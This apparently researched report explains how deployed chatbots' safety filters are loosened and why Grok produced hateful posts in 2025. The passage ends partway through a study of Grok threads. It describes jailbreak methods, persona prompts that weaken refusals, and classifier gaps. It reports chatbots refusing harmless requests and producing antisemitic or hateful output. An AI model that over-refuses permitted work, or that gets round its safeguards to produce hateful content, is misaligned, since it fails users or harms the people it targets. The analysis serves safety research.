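# Loosened safety filters in deployed chatbots: the harms that followed and whether they were foreseeable

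## What are a chatbot's safety filters, and what counts as loosening them?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what words come next. That text contains plenty of abuse, pornography and propaganda, and a model trained on it can write more of the same on request, so developers add safety filters. In the broad sense, a safety filter is any layer that keeps a chatbot from producing or publishing harmful output. This may involve training the model to refuse certain requests, giving it a standing instruction, checking its replies with a separate program, or limiting who can use the product.

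Developers keep adjusting these layers after release. Loosening is a change, deliberate or accidental, that makes a deployed chatbot produce or publish content it previously withheld. In July 2025, for example, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. Days earlier, its developer, xAI, had told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). To judge whether that one line caused the posts, and whether anyone should have expected them, we need to know what other safeguards were in place.

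### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem mocking an ethnic minority. Product limits apply before the model processes the request. The developer may require a minimum age, charge for a feature, or cap the number of requests an account can make in an hour. These limits restrict who can make requests and how often, regardless of the content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can also link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings.

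The software then assembles the model's input, which begins with the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the developer includes in every conversation and that users usually can't see. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes Claude's system prompt as providing current facts, such as the names of the company's products, and encouraging certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually.

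A chatbot may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, a business building on the model and the user, so OpenAI trains its models to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's written rules for model behaviour, distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits helping a user with a bomb. Avoiding abuse is a default, so a user who asks the chatbot to "roast" him should generally get a roast. The design therefore lets users and businesses loosen some restrictions, while OpenAI can change both the defaults and the hard rules.

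The user's message comes after the system prompt, often with retrieved material such as search results, earlier posts in a thread, or an uploaded document. Developers can filter this material, but it can also introduce harmful content into a reply. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's explanation of one such failure in Grok 4. When users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The retrieved material had changed without any change to the model. xAI responded by editing the system prompt.

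Harmful text inside an innocent request poses a similar difficulty. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,357 harmful passages, using nine harmless tasks such as translation and summarising. On average, the models gave a harmful response to the translation task for about 51 percent of the passages. Across all the tasks, Qwen3 responded harmfully on an average of almost four of the nine per passage, while Llama 3 did so on about one task for every five or six passages. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and a request for a translation does not look like one. Explicitly telling the models to run a safety check before responding substantially reduced the harmful responses, so a short instruction can tighten a chatbot's safeguards as well as loosen them.

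Post-training matters most when the model drafts its reply. This stage follows the initial learning from text and gives a model its manner, values and refusals. OpenAI described the usual sequence when writing about an update to its GPT-4o model. Engineers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and the model is adjusted to make higher-rated responses more likely. The model's refusal to write the mocking poem is therefore a strong tendency, not the result of a list of banned poems, and it can be weaker in contexts that training did not cover. Trained behaviour also doesn't always match the written rules. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind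 it.

If the model does write the poem, an output classifier may still stop it. This is a separate program that scores a drafted reply and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Chu and colleagues compared several widely used classifiers with human judgments on 600 responses. Two later versions of Meta's Llama Guard were about 80 percent accurate, roughly the same as OpenAI's Moderation API, while the first Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API were below 73 percent. Burying harmful passages in longer harmless text lowered the detection rate of four such safeguards by at least 25 percentage points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how classifiers can also steer replies: a suspicious score can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt mid-conversation, which steer the reply away from, for example, working malware.

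Human moderators are the last safety filter. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context and can ban the user, who can appeal. In describing its work against child sexual abuse material, OpenAI says that expert review happens only when a classifier flags something. Under that arrangement, human review is not an independent safeguard, because a classifier that flags less also sends less to the reviewers. When a chatbot posts directly to a social network, as Grok does, moderators can usually only delete posts that people have already seen.

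### Who can change a layer, and how fast

| Layer | Who can change it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone with access to the live prompt, plus a reviewer where the company requires one | Minutes |
| Classifier threshold | The engineers who run the classifier | Minutes to hours |
| Retrieved material | The team that runs search, and anyone who publishes on the web | Continuous |
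| Product limits | Product managers and engineers | Hours to days |
| Human moderation | Policy staff, who must brief or hire reviewers | Days to weeks |
| Post-training | Research teams with large computing resources | Weeks |

Published cases support the times for prompts and models; the others are estimates based on the work involved. In February 2025 someone at xAI added an instruction to Grok's live prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer publicly said a single employee had made the change and the company reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. The edit suppressed an answer rather than loosening a filter, but someone could have loosened a filter the same way. In May xAI reported another "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to prevent employees from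 changing it without review.

A prompt can also change without anyone editing its main text. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the July posts on an update to code upstream of the model, which had added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours.

Companies update models less often than they edit prompts. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. Each involved new post-training, and OpenAI evaluated the updated model before launch. Whether a prompt edit gets a comparable test depends on the company's practices. In the February case, according to the engineer, the employee edited the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

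Outsiders can see only some of the instructions developers give their chatbots. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its prompts, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found two for the model Haiku 4.5, one from October 2025 and one from January 2026, so the instructions had changed under the same product name. But Anthropic publishes only one version of the current core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search switched off. xAI also publishes Grok's prompts, yet when it blamed the July posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, Willison could not find that line in the published history. Published prompts are therefore useful evidence of what a developer told a chatbot to do, but they don't reliably show all of its instructions.

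### Five kinds of loosening

The simplest way to loosen a chatbot's safety filters is to delete a prohibition from the system prompt, such as "do not write demeaning jokes about ethnic groups." The chatbot then falls back on its training. Its behavior may change little if post-training taught it the same refusal, but if the deleted line was making up for a gap in that training, the chatbot can now produce the jokes.

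Adding an instruction to be bolder leaves every prohibition in place. The model then has to follow both the instruction and the prohibitions, and the wording doesn't specify how bold it should be. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". Tests by the New York Times partly support this. The Decoder reported that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, especially on government and the economy, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The tests measured political leaning, not hatefulness, but they suggest that an instruction can shift a model quickly and unevenly, with its training limiting the shift more on some subjects than on others.

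Raising a classifier's threshold lets more of the chatbot's drafts through without changing the drafts themselves. Suppose the classifier scores each draft for harm from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, drafts that score between 0.5 and 0.8 now reach the public. Developers usually do this to let through harmless replies that the classifier had wrongly blocked, but it also lets through harmful ones.

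Retraining a model towards a different target, such as a warmer or less preachy manner, alters its tendencies across all subjects at once and leaves no edited line for anyone to inspect. OpenAI admits that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A regression test, a fixed set of checks that the developer reruns after every change, can catch some of these problems, but only if it includes the relevant check.

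The remaining kind is adding a new feature or opening the chatbot to a new audience. The rules can stay the same while the number of things they have to cover grows. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and the company built new detection methods. This kind fits the definition slightly less well, since a chatbot that cannot edit photographs withholds edited photographs only in a trivial sense. It is reasonable to count it as loosening when the old limit, such as adults only or text only, itself protected people. A single release can combine several of the five kinds, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused the harm.

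### Missing filters and defeated ones

Some harmful outputs occur without any loosening of filters. For example, many of the models that produced the translations Chu and colleagues collected had apparently never learned to stop when an innocent task contained harmful material, so there was no restraint to loosen. A developer may well deserve criticism for such a gap, but for an omission rather than for loosening a filter.

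In other cases the filter is intact and a user gets around it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to avoid the model's refusals. The user might encode a forbidden request, translate it into a less common language or split it into harmless-looking parts. Musk gave a similar explanation for the July posts, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The new instruction is a competing explanation, but both could be true, because a change that makes a model more likely to do what the user asks also makes it easier to manipulate.

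Comparing a chatbot's replies before and after a change would show, in most cases, whether its filter was loosened. A tester would send both versions the same request, word for word, many times, since replies vary between runs. If only the newer version complies, the filter has loosened. If both comply, there was never a filter, or it was loosened earlier. If both refuse the plain request but answer a disguised one, the user bypassed the filter. Developers can run this test at any time, but outsiders mostly cannot, because the older version is gone from the public product and some layers of filtering were never visible.

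### The arithmetic of published harm

The layers act in sequence, so their effects multiply. An invented example makes this concrete. A chatbot drafts 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is hateful, and an output classifier catches 95 percent of the hateful ones. The number that gets through is

published = drafts × hateful share × (1 − catch rate),

or 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 a day. Suppose now that the developer raises the threshold and the catch rate falls to 80 percent, or that it adds an instruction that makes hateful drafts ten times as common, or that it does both.

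| Change (invented figures) | Hateful drafts a day | Catch rate | Published a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Looser classifier | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Bolder instruction | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| Both | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |

When the classifier's catch rate falls from 95 to 80 percent, the share of hateful replies it misses quadruples, from 5 to 20 percent. Combined with the tenfold increase from the other change, this raises the number that get past it from 50 to 2,000. Two teams could each have tested their own change, found the increase tolerable, and never checked the combined effect.

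OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives real figures of the same form, for images instead of text. OpenAI tested the image generator with prompts designed to break its rules, so the results don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0 percent) violated policy, and the checks together missed 27 of those 685 (3.9 percent). In a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before it draws, only 6.7 percent of images violated policy, but the checks missed 12.5 percent of those violations. These differences nearly cancelled out, so in each mode between 0.8 and 0.9 percent of all images were violations that escaped the checks.

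OpenAI's checks caught 96.1 percent of the violating images from one mode and 87.5 percent from the other, whereas the invented example assumes that the classifier performs equally well whatever the model drafts. A catch rate measured on earlier drafts may not hold for drafts written under a new instruction, so the true total in the example could be higher or lower than 2,000.

Similar caution applies to stacking filters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if each layer misses an attack with a certain probability, and the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of those probabilities. In OpenAI's standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8 percent of the violating images and the image check missed 12.7 percent. If the checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have escaped both, but 27 did. These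 numbers are small, but an excess is what one would expect if images that get past one check are more likely to get past the other. In thinking mode, multiplying the miss rates gives about 56 escapes, close to the 58 OpenAI counted.

Whether the model itself or the checks around it prevent most forbidden images depends on the subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results by policy area for a later model. Of the prompts designed to elicit hateful images, 87.7 percent ended in a harmless picture and the checks blocked 11.9 percent. Of the sexual prompts, 10.4 percent ended in a harmless picture and the checks blocked 89.1 percent. In each area, less than 1 percent of the prompts ended with a forbidden image reaching the user. Loosening the checks by the same amount would let through far more forbidden images in areas where the model itself prevents few of them. If the checks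 let through a tenth of what they now block, and all of it were forbidden imagery, the share of prompts ending with a forbidden image reaching the user would rise to about 1.6 percent for hate and about 9.4 percent for sexual content.

### What "foreseeable" means

For judging these changes, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonably careful developer could have anticipated that kind of harm with what was known at the time, even if nobody could have predicted the exact event. Courts and regulators use their own tests. Nobody at xAI could have predicted which user would provoke Grok on July 8, 2025, or what surname would be in the post. OpenAI makes a similar point about chatbots in general, that real use includes many rare cases that only show up at scale. The question is whether hateful posts of some kind were likely enough that a careful developer would have tested for them before making the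 change. Research published after a failure can explain it, and may show that a test would have caught it, but a developer is responsible only for what it knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, when it made the change.

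## Why do developers loosen filters, and what do strict ones cost?

A safety filter can fail by letting harmful replies through or by blocking harmless ones. Researchers call the second failure over-refusal, and it happens when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. In 2023 Meta's model Llama 2 answered the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" with a warning about illegal substances. That wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A refusal matters more when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The case for loosening filters starts from failures like these, which rarely make the news because there is no harmful reply to report.

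### How researchers measure over-refusal

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word that can also have a violent meaning, and others ask about violence in a video game. The researchers then lightly edited the questions to make 200 unsafe counterparts, turning "kill a Python process" (stopping a program) into "kill a person". Without the counterparts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Annotators marked each reply as an answer, a refusal or a mixture.

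With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without the prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent. Meta's researchers removed the prompt after this and other criticism. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost no safe questions, but it also answered more unsafe ones than any other model tested. Adding a safety instruction reduced its unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8 to 9.6 percent. GPT-4 balanced the two better, fully refusing 6.4 percent of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

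Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest correctly, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder prompts. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts that only sounded harmful. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. The voting was imperfect, and in the paper's own example, just under 2 percent of the "safe" prompts might really be toxic.

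Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer prompts of both kinds.

### Current models, and whether the trade-off is forced

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six commercial models through these and newer tests in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the safe questions in XSTest, so the old complaint that chatbots refuse questions about cans of coke is largely out of date. They still refused some harder harmless prompts, including some from a newer collection called FalseReject. The last column of the table shows how often they refused harmful requests from a test called HarmBench.

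| Model | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |

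With small exceptions, the models that refused harmless prompts more often also refused harmful ones more often. The rank correlation between the OR-Bench and HarmBench columns for the six models is about 0.94 for refusals by the models themselves, and 0.89 when Opus 5's classifier blocks are included. Six models is a small sample, and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, but the pattern that Cui and colleagues found in 2024 seems to hold here too.

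A larger audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), instead found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8 percent of harmless prompts and answering 0.16 percent of toxic ones harmfully, while Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.7 and 11.7 percent. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful replies, so a model that answered a toxic prompt harmlessly passed the audit's test. The audit also included weak models that handled neither kind of prompt well, and its two automated judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

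Changing a single model gives cleaner evidence than comparing different ones. In *OPIUM* (2026), researchers strengthened the internal signal that produces refusals in Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful compliance fell from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but full answers to harmless prompts also fell, from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. A more selective adjustment brought the figures to 27.5 and 61.3 percent, both better than in the unmodified model. On a Llama model, the selective method recovered much less. A crude change to refusals therefore does reduce one error while increasing the other, but the size of the trade-off depends on the method.

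All these tests use prompts that researchers chose because models find them difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for ordinary use. On 100,000 real English prompts, three open-weight models refused between 2.3 and 4.3 percent. Some of those refusals may have been correct. But if the hypothetical chatbot in the previous section, with its million replies a day, wrongly refused 1 percent of requests, it would turn away 10,000 harmless requests a day while publishing 50 hateful replies. One hateful reply can do far more harm than one needless refusal, so these totals don't show which kind of error does more harm overall. Still, a developer that counted only the hateful replies would miss most of the chatbot's errors.

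Strict filters also affect some groups more than others, and a filter meant to protect a group can stop its members from talking about themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might be discriminatory.

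Strict filters hinder researchers in sensitive fields more than most users. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent of the items, nearly always because of Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had refused 64 percent. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since the items could have contained material the restrictions are meant to block.

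### Intellectual freedom and adult content

OpenAI explained why it was loosening its filters when it revised the Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does no significant harm, and that the model should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims both to maximise users' autonomy where that is "safe and feasible" and to minimise harm. The new rules also allowed erotica and gore without warnings in "appropriate contexts", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*.

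In its 2026 commentary on the Spec, OpenAI gives an example of the caution it wants to remove. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The argument for loosening is strongest here, because the business is legal and asking for a justification prevents no harm. Erotica is harder, because it may be acceptable for adults but not for children, so the chatbot has to distinguish between them.

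In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults because he wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. He also said that restrictions added out of concern for mental health had made the chatbot less useful to many people without mental health problems. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* quotes his comparison with R-rated films and his remark that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

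OpenAI twice delayed its plan to allow erotic chats in ChatGPT, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Before the feature reached any users, these critics raised fears that it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* also gives a business reason, a shift of focus to other products. OpenAI still had no launch date in early September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

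The evidence for a commercial motive is weak in this case. NDTV wrote that Altman proposed the mode "to expand user engagement", but it cited no document or testimony, and investors were among the mode's opponents. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. A published commitment doesn't show what the company considered in private, so its motive remains uncertain.

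### The complaint of political bias

The best-known example of overcorrection came from Google's attempt to prevent bias in its Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, Gemini drew some of them as Black or Asian. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some innocuous prompts.

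Elon Musk complains more broadly that chatbots repeat the views of a left-leaning press. In June 2025 Grok told a user that political violence from the American right had been more frequent and deadlier than violence from the left since 2016. Musk called the answer false, said that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and promised to work on it. Within weeks, xAI gave Grok its instruction about political incorrectness. A test of political leaning cannot show whether Grok's answer was biased, because that depends on whether the answer was true.

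The general complaint has some support. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured perceptions, which may not be accurate. Other findings weaken the complaint. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that many earlier tests had forced models to pick from fixed answers, and that the same models answered differently when they could write freely or when the researchers reworded the question. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and because most conversations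 never touch politics, the estimate is compatible with a noticeable slant in the ones that do.

Even a proven political slant would not justify every remedy. Removing a chatbot's refusal to write ethnic insults, for example, would not correct a tendency to favour one side on taxes. Westwood and colleagues found that telling models to be neutral reduced the slant that respondents perceived, so developers have a narrower option than telling a chatbot to be bold.

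Developers also face government pressure consistent with Musk's complaint. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order entitled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of its complaints is about a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order applies only to government purchases and does not call for hateful content, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to adjust it. The order cannot explain Grok's praise of Hitler, which came two weeks earlier.

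### What users lose when filters tighten

The clearest evidence on tightened filters comes from Replika, an AI companion app whose developer removed erotic role-play in February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that this predicted mourning and a lower regard for the new version. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described romances with chatbots. Over time, the posts focused less on happy relationships and more on platform rules, technical problems and real-life consequences. People who post about these romances may differ from those who don't, and a change in topics does not measure distress.

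These losses are a reason not to tighten filters suddenly, and an equally strong reason not to launch an intimate feature before anyone has studied it, because the developer may have to withdraw it from people who have grown attached.

### Which loosening, with what testing

A developer can loosen a filter without being negligent. Llama 2's old system prompt made the model worse for ordinary users, and keeping it would also have harmed people. Negligence depends on which replies a change allows, and whether the developer examined the harmful ones as carefully as the harmless ones.

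Opus 5's classifier, not the model itself, accounted for almost three-quarters of its refusals of harmless prompts in the OR-Bench hard set, so retraining the model would leave most of those refusals in place. Raising the classifier's threshold would prevent many of them. But the same classifier stopped 34.6 percent of the HarmBench requests, and a developer that retested only the harmless prompts after the change would see fewer refusals without learning how many harmful requests now got an answer.

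## How can a small change make a chatbot hateful?

Raising a classifier's threshold releases replies the model was already drafting. Changing the model's instructions or training alters the drafts themselves, often on many more subjects than the developer intended. This can happen in four ways. A new phrase can prompt the model to produce the kind of writing in which it is common. An instruction to be bold can outweigh a trained refusal. A chatbot that matches the tone of a conversation can start to write like a hostile user. And training on a narrow set of bad examples can shift the model's whole persona, the character it adopts in its replies.

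### How a phrase calls up a style

A language model writes by estimating, again and again, which word is likely to come next, given the system prompt, the user's message and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps,

P(reply) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | context, word 1) × P(word 3 | context, words 1 and 2) × …,

where the upright bar means "given". The system prompt is part of the context at every step, so one new sentence in it can affect every word of every reply. Each word also joins the context for the next one, so a reply that opens with a sneer will probably go on sneering.

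The phrase "politically incorrect" appears in reviews of comedians and in newspaper columns, but also on forums where people use it to introduce racist claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of every million passages in the training text are hateful, and that 10 of those contain the phrase. Of the other 999,000 passages, about 200 contain it. Then 10 of the 210 passages with the phrase are hateful, or 4.8 percent, which is nearly fifty times the overall rate of 0.1 percent. Post-training moves a chatbot's replies a long way from the average of the web, so the example shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size in a real product.

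Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by Grok's posts of July 2025, because language models first learn from unfiltered online text. Mahadevan, the Poynter expert, told Czopek that Grok had also learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant.

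*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) measured how toxic a system prompt can make a chatbot. In March 2023 the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, 90 personas in turn, including dictators, journalists, athletes and bare descriptions such as "a good person". They asked the model to say something, usually something bad, about more than 120 subjects under each persona, such as countries, religions and professions. Google's Perspective API scored the responses for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from several attempts. They also measured how often the model complied when they asked outright for something toxic.

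| Persona | Toxicity score | Complied with toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

These scores overstate what an ordinary user would have seen, since most of the requests were negative and only the worst attempt counted. In a second, less demanding test, the model completed 2,000 phrases from an existing collection, once per persona. Its average score rose from 0.09 with no persona to between 0.42 and 0.53 with three bad ones. Chu and colleagues later found that Perspective also makes errors. These could make the ranking of similar personas unreliable, but they can hardly explain a gap of more than fivefold between "a bad person" and no persona.

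Dictators predictably scored higher for toxicity than businesspeople. It is less obvious why journalists scored higher than athletes, or why the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled the model's toxicity. The researchers suggest that the model's positive or negative associations with a person strongly influence the result. If so, a developer who chooses a persona also brings in whatever the training text associates with it, including things the developer has never read.

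"Politically incorrect" is a milder cue than "a bad person", and the models of 2025 had much more safety training than GPT-3.5 Turbo. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much hatred the milder cue would produce in a current chatbot. The experiment does show that a few words in the system prompt, with no change to the model, were once enough to make a mostly polite chatbot abusive.

### When boldness meets a refusal

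As the last column of the table shows, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with toxic requests four times as often when playing a businessperson as it did without a persona, although its toxicity score barely rose. Even the persona of "a normal person" nearly tripled its compliance. Playing a human character seems to have weakened the model's refusals whether or not the character was unpleasant.

One plausible reason is that the model's usual refusals were worded in a way that doesn't fit a persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically declined by apologising and explaining that, "as an AI language model", it could not use hurtful language. A system prompt that tells the model to speak as a boxer or a banker makes those opening words unlikely, so it has to begin differently, and most other openings lead to an answer.

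An instruction to be bold creates a similar conflict without naming a character. OpenAI ranks instructions by their author, but that ranking can't settle the conflict when the developer wrote both the bold line and the prohibition. The model then has to weigh them case by case, and the wording matters. The line that xAI added in July 2025 allowed politically incorrect claims only "as long as they are well substantiated". That condition was probably weaker than the permission, because a model can adopt a bold tone in any reply, but a short reply in a heated thread leaves little room for the evidence needed to substantiate a claim.

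The position of an instruction probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. Deshpande and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt, ahead of everything else. Users of X have got similar results by putting the request in an ordinary post, which reaches the model much later. So an instruction in either place can overcome a model's refusal. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide?* that models can act unpredictably when their hidden instructions conflict with others, though this is his expert judgment rather than a measured result.

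The New York Times ran the closest thing to a controlled test of a bold instruction. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from a research group at the University of Chicago, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In May, Grok had declined to say. With the July prompt, which included the instruction about political incorrectness, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

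While other answers moved to the right, about a third of Grok's answers had moved to the left by July 11, most of them on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that xAI's first update after the posts about Hitler pushed the answers sharply left, and that the company reversed this within days. A version of Grok for businesses, without the editorial instructions, gave fairly neutral answers throughout, so those instructions evidently caused much of the political slant.

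The prompt alone may not explain Grok's behaviour. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, called it credulous to blame a system prompt update, because such tweaks don't make other models express Nazi views. If the update did lead to the posts, he argued, xAI had been much laxer about safety than other developers. The results from 2023 show that his claim about other models doesn't hold for all of them at all times. But it fits an informal experiment from 2025 or later, in which a CNN correspondent asked several chatbots to write in the tone of a white nationalist. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*, Grok, like the others, noted that the request was sensitive and might lead to antisemitic tropes, but it then wrote an antisemitic tirade. The correspondent repeated the test several times.

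Hateful output therefore depends on both the prompt and the training. A bold line in the prompt that has little effect on a model with firm refusals has a large effect on one without them. A developer who finds a prompt harmless on one model therefore learns rather little about how the next will respond to it.

### Taking on the tone of a thread

Models learn from text full of conversations in which people match each other's tone, so that a polite question usually gets a polite answer and an insult often gets an insult back. A model that predicts likely replies will reproduce this pattern to some extent without any instruction, and an instruction to match the tone of a post strengthens it. xAI named an instruction of this kind as one of the causes of the July posts, in an account that Willison also quotes.

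On a social network, the worst-behaved person in a thread often sets its tone. A chatbot like Grok replies when somebody tags it, and people who want it to say something outrageous have more reason to tag it, and to keep tagging it, than people who are just reading. Each reply joins the public thread, so once the chatbot has written something hostile, those words are part of the context for the next request.

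*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how this works in practice. It covers 182,707 public threads involving Grok, with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. A program called Detoxify scored Grok's replies for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity. Three annotators then read every reply that scored above the program's thresholds.

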